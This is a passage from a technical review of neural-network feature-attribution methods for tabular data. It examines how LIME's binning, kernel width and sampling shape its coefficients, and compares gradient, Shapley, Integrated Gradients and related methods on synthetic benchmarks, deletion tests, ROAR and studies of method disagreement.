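| 2 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +0.16 |

x1 therefore counts against this applicant, hardly matters, or counts in her favour, depending on σ. Each slope is correct for its neighbourhood. A small neighbourhood suits questions about small changes to her entries, and a large one suits comparisons with quite different people.

### The link to SmoothGrad

For noise of 1, the slopes at (3, 1, 0) are the same numbers that SmoothGrad gave by averaging gradients over noisy copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that this is always so for a version they call C-LIME, which uses normal noise around the row, equal weights and no feature selection. The argument is short:

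1. With independent noise, the slope of a linear fit for feature i is cov(a_i, f(a))/σ², where a is the artificial row and cov is the covariance.
2. The normal density has a derivative equal to −(a_i − x_i)/σ² times itself. Integration by parts therefore turns cov(a_i, f(a)) into σ² times the average of ∂f/∂a_i, a result known as Stein's lemma.
3. Dividing by σ² leaves the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad estimates.

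C-LIME's slopes are therefore sensitivities, like SmoothGrad's. Multiplying them by the differences from the average row, (2, −1, −1), gives about (3.25, −2.65, −0.34), which add up to 0.26 instead of −2.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small networks trained on data from 10,503 Polish companies, some of them bankrupt, and 12,330 online shopping sessions. They left out categorical columns. The gap between C-LIME and SmoothGrad shrank as the number of artificial rows grew and was mostly gone at about 100. SmoothGrad settled faster, probably because its estimates vary less. In the example network, with σ = 1 and 100 artificial rows, the slope for x1 has a standard error of about 0.09 from C-LIME's linear fit and 0.05 from SmoothGrad. Each gradient contains a rate for every feature, whereas each run of the network for C-LIME adds only one number. But C-LIME also works for models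 without usable gradients.

### What the standard version does with numbers

The widely used Python package takes a different route by default. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe it for numerical columns:

1. Cut each column at its quartiles into four bins, so that each bin holds a quarter of the training rows.
2. For each artificial row, pick a bin at random in every column and draw a value from a normal distribution restricted to that bin.
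3. Replace each value by 1 if it falls in the same bin as the row to explain, and by 0 otherwise.
4. Weight the artificial row by e^(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of columns in which its bin differs.
5. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros, with a small penalty on large coefficients.

For a categorical column, the LIME package draws a category at random according to its frequency in the training data and records whether it matches the category in the row being explained.

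A coefficient then belongs to a range of values. In the Boston housing data, Oh's row has an lstat of 7.53, which lies in a bin from roughly 7.0 to 11.4. With enough artificial rows, the coefficient approaches

β_j = (average output with feature j in the row's bin) − (average output with feature j in another bin)

Both averages use the kernel weights, and with a very wide kernel they are plain averages. The coefficient is therefore a difference in output, measured in dollars if the network predicts prices. For the default version in regression, this contradicts Oh's claim that LIME provides only relative contribution values.

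Two bins per column with one value in each are enough for an example. Let x1 be 3 or −1, x2 be 1 or 3, and x3 be 0 or 2, so that the row (3, 1, 0) has the first value in every column. There are eight possible artificial rows, and with equal weights the coefficients are:

| Feature | Average output in the row's bin | Average output in the other bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (6 + 7 + 13 + 15)/4 = 10.25 | (3 + 5 + 9 + 11)/4 = 7 | 3.25 |
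| x2 | (6 + 7 + 3 + 5)/4 = 5.25 | (13 + 15 + 9 + 11)/4 = 12 | −6.75 |
| x3 | (6 + 13 + 3 + 9)/4 = 7.75 | (7 + 15 + 5 + 11)/4 = 9.5 | −1.75 |

The coefficients add up to −5.25, but the prediction is only 2.625 below the average of the eight outputs, 8.625. Garreau and von Luxburg point out a more general reason why completeness fails. Apart from sampling noise, all rows that share the same bins get the same explanation, even when the network predicts different values for them. LIME treats lstat values of 7.1 and 11.3 as the same because they share a bin, but 11.5 falls in the next bin, so moving from 11.3 to 11.5 can change all the coefficients.

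The software also draws each column separately, so many of its artificial rows combine values that never occur together.

### How settings cancel or reverse a coefficient

The source code of the Python package, *lime tabular*, sets the default kernel width to 0.75·√d for d columns. The R version uses √d, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*. For 13 columns, these widths are 2.7 and 3.6. With the Python default, an artificial row that shares no bins with the row being explained still gets 41% of the weight of one that shares every bin, so the "local" explanation averages over most of the table.

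A narrower kernel keeps the other features closer to the explained row. In the two-bin example, the coefficients change as follows:

| Kernel width | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 3.25 | −6.75 | −1.75 |
| Python default, 1.30 | 3.18 | −6.82 | −1.67 |
| Towards zero | 3 | −7 | −1 |

The last line is occlusion, with the other bin's value as the replacement. Garreau and von Luxburg instead give zero as the limit for every coefficient, and their experiments show coefficients shrinking to zero. The penalty on large coefficients probably explains this, because their formula for the fit without a penalty gives the occlusion values. With 13 features and four bins each, fewer than one artificial row in a million differs from the explained row in at most one bin. A sample of 5,000 would normally contain none, so a very narrow kernel leaves almost no data to fit, and the penalty pushes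 the coefficients toward zero.

Between these extremes, a coefficient can change sign. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a non-linear model trained on wine data, where one feature's coefficient was negative at some kernel widths and positive at others. They recommend large widths, partly to avoid these sign changes.

For a linear model, the default version's coefficients depend on the bins but not on the kernel width. Each coefficient equals the model's weight w_j times the difference between the mean value in the row's bin and the average of the other bins' means. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the row has the value 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 3.33·w_j. With five bins, the row falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the coefficient is 0 however large w_j is. The analyst can therefore reduce a feature's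 coefficient to zero by changing a setting that has nothing to do with the network, although a zero for a middling value is defensible in itself, since any method that measures from the average gives one.

The kernel width can do the same in a variant that weights artificial rows by their actual distance. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) used the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight additional irrelevant features. At a width of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two weights are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature dropped out of the explanation. The default package weights rows differently, so this result is a warning about customised versions.

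### Variation between runs

LIME draws its artificial rows at random, so two runs on the same row give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples. The weights limit the influence of distant rows, but they also reduce the effective sample size, which makes the fit noisier. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

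Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on each row, typically with 1,000 or 5,000 artificial rows, and the coefficients scattered around the values given by their formula. With four bins and nearly equal weights, the standard error of a coefficient is about s·√(16/(3n)), where n is the number of artificial rows and s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. This is 3.3% of s for n = 5,000 and 23% for n = 100. If the surrogate typically misses a house price by $3,000, coefficients from the default 5,000 rows vary by about $100 between runs. This variation is harmless for a feature with a coefficient of $5,000, but two features with nearly equal coefficients will often swap ranks, and feature selection can drop one of them from the list.

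The simplest remedy is to draw more artificial rows. Drawing four times as many halves the error. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a forest with 1,000 trees 5,000 times in under three seconds, and small networks are fast too. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem requires more than 10^17 rows for a formal guarantee with 13 features and four bins, so it is not a practical guide to how many to draw.

Other remedies change the sampling or measure its effect. DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, fits the surrogate to a cluster of real training rows near the one to explain. This removes the randomness and the impossible rows, but a cluster may contain too few rows for a reliable fit. Visani and colleagues (2020) keep the random draws, run LIME several times and compute two stability indices, which measure how consistently the runs select the same features and how well their coefficients agree.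 The LIME package's documentation also lists a setting that fixes the random numbers. Every run then returns the same list, which hides the sampling error from the user but doesn't remove it.

### What repeatability is worth

Oh lists repeatability as one of NNexplainer's advantages over LIME. NNexplainer has no random step, so it avoids sampling error, but in the example network that error is small compared with the effect of LIME's settings. With σ = 1 and 5,000 artificial rows, the slope for x1 varies by about 0.013 between runs, while changing σ from 0.1 to 1 moves it by 0.38. Calculating the slope exactly at each σ would make both results repeatable, but they would still differ. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that a study should report.

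Even a repeatable method can give very different explanations to nearly identical applicants, and this kind of instability matters more to them. In the earlier example where x1 rises from 1.99 to 2.01, its share doubles under gradient times input, and also under NNexplainer if the network has no bias terms. The C-LIME slope with σ = 1 only rises from 1.34 to 1.35, so the two applicants get nearly identical explanations, even allowing for sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad explanations always change gradually as the input changes, and more gradually with larger σ. The default version of LIME lacks this property because it uses bins, and its coefficients can jump at a bin boundary.

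Repeatability still has practical value, because a lender who refuses an applicant should be able to give the same reason each time the applicant or a regulator asks. But Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values are repeatable too, and they give different lists for the row (3, 1, 0).

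## Testing attributions against known answers

Researchers could not use the Boston housing data to check whether NNexplainer, LIME or SHAP was right about a row, because nobody knows the correct contributions. They have therefore built tests in which the correct contributions, or a substitute for them, are known.

| Test | What counts as correct | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data made by a known rule | The contributions in the rule | The network has learned the rule |
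| A network with known behaviour | What the network computes | "Contribution" has one agreed meaning for that computation |
| Deletion | Replacing the top-ranked features changes the output most | The network's outputs for the altered rows are meaningful |
| ROAR (remove and retrain) | A new network, trained without the top-ranked features, loses the most accuracy | The new network needs the same features as the old one |

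In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish truth about the data from truth about the model. Suppose that income alone determines who repays in an artificial dataset, but a network trained on it has also learned to use the district. The district's share should be zero if the attribution is meant to describe the data, but not if it is meant to describe the network. An applicant who asks why this network refused her needs an account of the network's behaviour, even if it relies on a feature that doesn't affect repayment.

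Early benchmarks for tables derived their known answers from the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tables with adjustable settings. The user knows how the columns depend on each other, so she can efficiently calculate conditional averages and use them to obtain Shapley values. These values use conditional replacement, so the benchmark's standard favours one side of the dispute about correlated columns.

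OpenXAI followed in 2022 with real datasets and a generator that draws clusters of normally distributed rows and supplies a correct attribution for each cluster. *XAI-Units* points out that these attributions are those of the most accurate possible model, which a trained network may not match.

### Additive rules with weak, medium and strong effects

In their preprocessing simulation, Koenen and Wright gave all features the same strength. A second simulation varies the strength but keeps the additive rule. Four of the 12 features have a coefficient of 0.1, four have 0.4 and four have 1. The features are numerical, binary or categorical with four categories. The numerical ones have linear effects, piecewise linear effects or effects with jumps.

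Koenen and Wright standardised the numerical columns, one-hot coded the categorical ones, trained 200 networks and again measured the correlation between each feature's attributions and its true effects. The methods fell into clear groups:

- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad failed again, whatever the strength of the effect.
- Gradient times input, and therefore LRP-0, came close to the true effects when these were linear. For non-linear effects the correlations were only moderate, even for the strongest features.
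- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were accurate in all settings.
- DeepSHAP and expected gradients were accurate too, and tended to do better on weak and medium effects. The versions of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP that use the RevealCancel rule did particularly well on binary and categorical features.

Gradient times input fails on effects with jumps because the rule is flat on both sides of a jump, so the slope and the product are zero there. A trained network replaces the jump with a steep ramp, so a row close to the ramp can get a large product while all other rows get a product near zero.

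The negative correlations of plain gradients for binary features probably have a different cause. These features take only the values 0 and 1 in training, so the data don't directly constrain the network's slope at either value. The slope can have the wrong sign even when the network's predictions at both values are correct.

The good results of the other methods are less informative than they look. If a network is exactly additive, its output is a constant plus one function f_i for each feature, so occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same reference row all give f_i(x_i) − f_i(x′_i). They disagreed about the example network because of its interaction of +1, but these simulated rules have no interactions and no correlated features. Koenen and Wright acknowledge both limits, which exclude many of the difficulties of real tables.

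The correlation also leaves the size of the attributions unchecked. A method that made every share ten times too large would still score 1.

### Finding the relevant features

Koenen and Wright also tested whether attributions can identify the features that affect the target, which were 10 of the 20 in the data. For each test row, they selected the 10 features with the largest absolute attributions and used the F1 score to compare them with the 10 relevant features. Because both sets are the same size, the score equals the share of selected features that are relevant, and random guessing would give about 0.5. They varied the amount of training data and repeated the test 500 times.

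Plain gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, even with little training data. The Shapley-based methods outperformed gradients on non-linear effects when there was a lot of data, and DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable method overall. Gradient times input and LRP-0 performed poorly on non-linear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single reference row did clearly worse than in the other simulation, even when the reference was the mean.

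Even a correct list of contributions could not get a perfect score in this test, because an irrelevant feature with a small, accidental weight can easily outrank a relevant one whose value is close to its mean. An analyst who wants to know which columns a network uses can therefore learn more from gradients over many rows.

### Katakam's benchmark

Katakam tested AGOP-IxG, which filters a row's gradient through the average of the training gradients, against four other methods. Each of the three artificial tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 standardised features and three classes. A row's class is the one with the highest score after the addition of random noise, and the tasks differ in how they calculate the scores (Katakam numbers the features from 0):

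| Task | Class scores | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of x0 to x4 | 5 |
| Sparse non-linear | sin(x0) + x1²; x2·x3 + x4; cos(x0 + x1) + x3² | 5 |
| Interaction | x0·x1 + x2; x3·x4 + x5; x0·x3 + x1·x4 | 6 |

Katakam trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each task and turned every attribution into positive shares that add up to 1. The rank correlation compares the order of the estimated and true shares within each row. The noise share is the part of the attribution assigned to irrelevant features, so lower is better. Both are averages over four repetitions, and the times are for a test set of 1,000 rows.

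| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: rank correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: noise share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 7% | 0.516 | 24% | 0.534 | 40% | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP (DeepSHAP) | 0.642 | 16% | 0.511 | 41% | 0.466 | 50% | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 25% | 0.403 | 45% | 0.432 | 53% | 2 |
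| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 30% | 0.400 | 46% | 0.431 | 54% | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 17% | 0.358 | 62% | 0.230 | 63% | 14–15 |

AGOP-IxG has the highest rank correlation and the lowest noise share on every task, though it barely beats SHAP in rank correlation on the sparse task. It also takes a small fraction of SHAP's time. LIME does well on the linear task, where a linear surrogate has the right form, but comes last on the other two. LIME also narrowly beats AGOP-IxG on the linear task on a third measure, the overlap between the true and estimated top features (0.915 against 0.895).

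The rank correlations look low partly because of ties. On the linear task, all 15 noise features have a true share of zero. A method that ranks the five relevant features perfectly but gives the noise features tiny, unequal shares reaches only 0.76, so 0.707 is close to the practical maximum. On the sparse task, each class score uses only two or three features. If the true shares there also come from the score of the row's own class, the practical maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62, and neither AGOP-IxG nor SHAP could have done much better.

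The true shares on the two non-linear tasks raise a more serious problem. Katakam calculated them by taking the gradient of the true score and multiplying it by the feature values. They are gradient times input for the rule, and a different definition of contribution would give different answers. Take a row of the interaction task with x0 = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, whose first class score is x0·x1 + x2 = 1.8:

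| Definition | x0 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, as shares | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Shapley values from the average row, as shares | 28% | 28% | 44% |

The feature x2 ranks last by one definition and first by the other, so a method that returned the exact Shapley values of the rule would get a poor rank correlation for this row. Only the linear task avoids this problem, because the two definitions agree there.

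Plain gradient times input ranked fourth or fifth everywhere, so the choice of standard helped it little. The network's gradients are evidently much noisier than the rule's. AGOP-IxG mixes in gradients from the training rows, which may move its lists closer to the rule but further from what the network does at the row being explained.

Katakam proposed AGOP-IxG and also designed the tasks and chose the measures used to test it. All methods ran with fixed, untuned settings, which is fair to a limited extent, but an independent test would be more convincing.

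### Whether the network learned the rule

When a test scores attributions against a known rule, the network may have learned something other than that rule. A method could then score low because it described the network correctly. One response is to train the network on so much data that the difference between the rule and what the network learned becomes small.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, tested attributions on an artificial climate problem with known answers. Their network has 458 inputs, which stand for sea surface temperatures around the globe. The target is a sum of piecewise linear effects, one for each input. Each effect passes through zero, so an input's true contribution relative to zero is the value of its effect. They generated a million samples and used 900,000 for training, far more than real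 climate records offer. In their view, comparing attributions with the true contributions is fair only if the network approximates the target function very closely, and some discrepancy always remains.

Accuracy is an incomplete check here because the inputs are correlated. When two columns nearly always move together, a network can rely on them in different proportions than the known function does and still predict almost perfectly on rows like the training data.

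Koenen and Wright used independent features, so the fit of their networks is more informative. With linear effects in three strengths, the 12 features produce a variance of about 4·(1 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 4.68, and the noise adds 1. The exact rule would therefore explain about 82% of the variance in the target. The networks explained 81%, so they had learned almost all of the rule. In the two non-linear cases they explained 60%, compared with 38% and 20% for a linear model, so they had clearly learned some of the non-linear structure, though perhaps not all of it.

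A single weak feature accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in the linear case, so a network can fail to learn it with almost no increase in error. A low correlation for such a feature may therefore reflect the network's failure to learn it rather than a fault in the attribution method.

Katakam replies to the objection by leaving out rows that the network misclassifies, where a large share for a noise feature might correctly describe how the network made its mistake. But a network can also use noise features to reach the right class. On the two non-linear tasks, Katakam's networks classified every training row correctly, including rows whose labels were wrong because of the added noise. To fit those labels, they had to learn patterns that are not in the rule, probably using irrelevant features. Some of the "noise share" in the results may therefore be accurate.

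With classifiers, the network can differ from the rule in another way. Adding the same quantity to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the training data cannot determine the logit of a single class. Katakam's methods still explain one logit, and on the linear task their attributions are judged against the rule's score for one class.

### Taking the answer from the network

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the objection by measuring each feature's true importance on the trained network. Their network takes three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and learns to decide whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6. To measure a feature's importance in a row, they lower its value by one step and record the change in the network's output. The altered row is still on the grid of possible inputs, and they don't need a reference row.

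They measure similarity by adding up, over the features, the smaller of the true and the estimated share. Identical lists score 1.

| Method | Similarity to the one-step change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE, a method based on decision rules | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The plain gradient easily scores best, but this result was almost certain because a step of 0.01 is so small that the output changes by almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. In the example network at (3, 1, 0), lowering x1 or x2 by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02 and lowering x3 changes nothing, so the true shares are 50%, 50% and 0%. The gradient matches them exactly. Exact Shapley values from the average row, with their signs removed, have shares of 35%, 55% and 10% and score 0.85, although they are correct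 Shapley values.

Plain gradients come first here and fail in Koenen and Wright's simulation because this test measures sensitivity and theirs measures contribution.

*XAI-Units* takes the opposite route and does without training. It pairs artificial datasets with networks whose weights the developers set by hand, so there is no doubt about what a network computes. Each of the tabular pairs isolates one kind of behaviour, like a unit test for a piece of software:

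- A category cancels the effect of a numerical feature, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring.
- A value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero does. Gradient times input necessarily assigns nothing to such a value.
- A category determines the weight of a numerical feature, as when salary counts differently for younger and older clients.
- Some features add the same amount to every class's logit and so have no effect on the probabilities.

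These tests can expose software errors as well as weaknesses in methods. While running them, the developers found a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method.

Knowing the model's weights still doesn't determine each feature's contribution. Suppose a score is the salary multiplied by 1 for younger clients and by 3 for older ones, and an older client with a salary of 2 scores 6. Making her young would lower the score by 4, and setting her salary to 0 would lower it by 6. These changes add up to 10, so any "true" pair of contributions that adds up to 6 depends on a convention for dividing the interaction between age and salary.

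Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, start from an ordinary trained network and convert it into a decision tree that returns the same output for every row. Their algorithm, RENTT, works exactly for ReLU and other piecewise linear functions and approximately for smooth ones. In the example network, each question in the tree would be whether a unit is active:

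1. Is x1 + x2 greater than 1?
2. Is 2·x2 + x3 greater than x1?

The two answers lead to one of four endpoints, each with its own linear formula. For the row (3, 1, 0), the answers are yes and no, which lead to the formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2. OpenBox and Aletheia use the same regions and formulas. Each question can involve many features, so a large tree is no easier to read than the network. Monke and colleagues therefore summarise the tree as feature importances for a single row, a region or the whole dataset.

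Monke and colleagues call these importances "ground truth" and report that LIME, SHAP and BreakDown give different results, increasingly so in more complex cases. Where they knew the correct answer, only RENTT's importances matched it. The tree is an exact copy of the network, but measuring importance also requires choosing a reference point. For the row (3, 1, 0), the formula gives x2 a term of 2 measured from zero and −2 measured from the average row, and both follow from the same endpoint. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison may therefore favour the tester's preferred one. SHAP is therefore not necessarily wrong when its answer differs from RENTT's.

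The conversion also allows a consistency check. The network and the tree are the same function in two forms, so an attribution method that depends only on the function should return the same list for both. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so they pass automatically, apart from sampling error.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

Deletion tests don't require a known rule, so they also work on real data. The tester replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and watches the output. In the example network, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients from the average row all rank x1 highest, then x3, then x2. Replacing the features with their averages in this order changes the output from 6 to 3, then 4, then 8. Because the test uses only the order of the features, all three methods get the same result despite their different attribution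 values.

Some related tests use the attribution values. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied five measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion on 32 real datasets. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, so the results apply to neural networks only by analogy.

The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the changes in a model's prediction when features are replaced. Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy. On rows that all the models classified correctly, the groups' average scores were 0.81 to 0.94 for occlusion, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. But an occlusion score is itself the change in the prediction when a feature is replaced, so the test largely compares occlusion with itself, as Pereira and colleagues suspect.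 On selectivity, a deletion test that uses only the ranking of the features, the three methods' averages were within about 0.04 of each other in every group.

Two other measures record how much an explanation changes when the row changes slightly. LIME was generally the most stable and KernelSHAP usually the least. LIME also had the lowest faithfulness scores, so its stability is not evidence of accuracy. KernelSHAP's instability may come mostly from sampling, because it ran each model on only 200 altered rows per explanation, or about two per feature for datasets that averaged 93 features.

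The fifth measure, complexity, is higher when an explanation spreads over more features. It rose mainly with the number of columns. More accurate models did not generally have better explanations.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports another deletion benchmark. All the methods in it explain the paper's own predictor, which is not a feed-forward network. For each new row, a foundation model helps find similar training rows, and a linear formula fitted partly to those rows makes the prediction. The predictor's own explanation multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean. The gradient methods ran on a surrogate network.

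Eisenberg and colleagues replaced features with their means in 10 real datasets and measured how steadily the probability of the predicted class fell. A score of 1 would mean that the probability fell with every replacement, however slightly.

| Explanation | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| REAL-X, a network trained to select features | 0.534 |
| The predictor's own coefficients | 0.470 |
| Gradient times input, on the surrogate | 0.454 |
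| LIME | 0.449 |
| Integrated Gradients, on the surrogate | 0.417 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.384 |

REAL-X came first on this test but did badly on another. A new classifier given only the features selected by REAL-X reproduced the predictor's class in 50% of cases, compared with 89% when the predictor's own coefficients were used to select the features. The deletion score also depends on the model. A simplified predictor with one linear formula for all rows scored higher than the full version (0.610 against 0.530), although it was less accurate (76% against 90%). A simple model's output may fall more steadily as features are removed, which has little to do with the quality of the explanation.

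Eisenberg and colleagues state that deletion cannot establish whether an explanation finds the features behind a label, so they added four artificial tasks to test this. LIME, applied to the foundation model, did best on three of them, with an F1 score of 0.96 on the task with 46 irrelevant features. In Katakam's benchmark, however, LIME came last on both non-linear tasks. The two studies differ in their models, rules and measures, so a method's rank in one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank in another.

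### Removing features and retraining

Deletion has the weakness that a network may react oddly to altered rows, so a large drop could come from the strangeness of the row rather than the importance of the feature. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR in 2019 to avoid this. Katakam applied it to two real datasets as follows:

1. Calculate attributions for the training rows and average them into one ranking of the features.
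2. Replace the top 5% of features with their training means in every row, for training and testing alike.
3. Train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

The new network was trained without the removed values, so constant columns are not unusual inputs for it. Katakam summarises the results as the area under the accuracy curve. Dividing this area by 0.5, the range of the removed fraction, gives the average accuracy. A lower value means the method found more useful features.

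| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Gradient times input | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP (DeepSHAP) | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 80.1% | 75.7% |

The methods nearly tie, with a total spread of less than 2 percentage points on each dataset. AGOP-IxG, the winner on the artificial tasks, comes last on Adult and third on Credit. Katakam attributes the difference from the artificial tasks to ROAR's use of one global ranking, which gives little information about single rows.

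The datasets also made differences hard for the test to detect. In Credit Card Default, about 78% of customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate than Katakam's original network, which reached 77.4%. Since the network did no better than this baseline, removing useful features could hardly lower its accuracy. On Adult, always predicting the lower income class gives about 75% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the original network.

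With four of the five methods, accuracy on Adult even rose to about 82% after the first removals. According to Katakam, this happens because the new network switches to correlated columns. One-hot coding makes this easy because if the tester blanks out the column for "divorced", the new network can often recover it from the zeros in all the other marital-status columns.

ROAR measures how much accurate prediction from a table depends on certain columns, not how much the original network relied on them. If income appears in two identical columns and the original network uses only one, a new network trained without that column can use the other and predict just as well, so a correct attribution looks useless.

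### Results by method

None of these tests includes NNexplainer. In a ReLU network without bias terms, however, NNexplainer's contributions equal gradient times input, so the results for gradient times input apply to NNexplainer.

| Method | Favourable findings | Unfavourable findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Finds relevant features (Koenen and Wright); matches the effect of one small step, 0.98 (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | Correlations with true contributions near zero or negative (Koenen and Wright) |
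| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | Accurate for linear effects (Koenen and Wright) | Poor for non-linear effects (Koenen and Wright); gradient times input fourth or fifth of five on artificial tasks (Katakam) |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Accurate contributions for all additive rules tested (Koenen and Wright) | Weaker at finding relevant features (Koenen and Wright) |
| DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Accurate contributions, and reliable at finding relevant features (Koenen and Wright) | DeepSHAP about 16 times slower than Integrated Gradients (Katakam) |
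| KernelSHAP | More faithful than LIME on real data (Pereira and colleagues) | Unstable with 200 runs per explanation (Pereira and colleagues); lowest deletion score (Eisenberg and colleagues) |
| LIME | Close second on a linear task (Katakam); best on three of four feature-finding tasks (Eisenberg and colleagues) | Last on both non-linear tasks (Katakam); lowest faithfulness (Pereira and colleagues) |
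| Occlusion | Near-perfect faithfulness, on a test that repeats its own calculation (Pereira and colleagues) | Level with LIME and KernelSHAP on selectivity (Pereira and colleagues) |
| AGOP-IxG | Highest rank correlation on all three artificial tasks, in its proposer's own test (Katakam) | No advantage under ROAR (Katakam) |
| RENTT | Matches the known answers in its developers' own tests (Monke and colleagues) | May not scale to complex networks and data (Monke and colleagues) |

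## Why methods disagree and what an attribution cannot show

The row (3, 1, 0) now has more than half a dozen different lists of attributions, most of them calculated correctly. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often methods disagree in practice and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the sizes of the attributions were not comparable across methods. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

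Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table uses them to compare Integrated Gradients with the average row as baseline, (2.4, −3.6, −0.8), and gradient times input, (6, 2, 0). The first four measures use only each method's top two features.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, if they also have the same position | 0 |
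| Sign agreement | The same, if they also have the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, if both position and sign match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the two rankings match | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both lists put in the same order | 0.67 |

They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether each defendant's commercial risk score was high or low. German Credit has 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. The models included a ReLU network with four hidden layers and a logistic regression.

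Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair conflicted strongly with both in the second. For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple rows. Sampling error can hardly explain the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 sets of features, which gives exact Shapley values.

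Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most other measures, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. It was computed on the top five of seven features, and two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features and so more possible orderings. The network also performed poorly there, with 70% accuracy, about the same as labeling every applicant a good risk.

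### How practitioners choose

In an online study, 25 participants each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third which explanation looked more plausible. In 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

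Choosing an explanation because it seems plausible is risky. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who chose the explanation that matched their expectations would miss that warning.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

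Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison with their own network, which predicted whether defendants reoffended within two years instead of predicting their risk score. They found the same kind of disagreement but explained it differently.

### Different reference points

Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mostly because they use different reference points, not because they differ in quality. They say the methods' values are often nearly proportional across rows, even when the methods rank features differently within a row.

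Two features from their simulation show how this can happen. X1 has a mean of 0, X2 has a mean of 2, and both have a coefficient of 1. For a row with X1 = 1.5 and X2 = 2, the contributions are (1.5, 2) measured from zero and (1.5, 0) measured from the means. X2 therefore ranks first when measured from zero and last when measured from the means. Its contribution shifts by the same 2 in every row, so the correlation over the dataset does not change.

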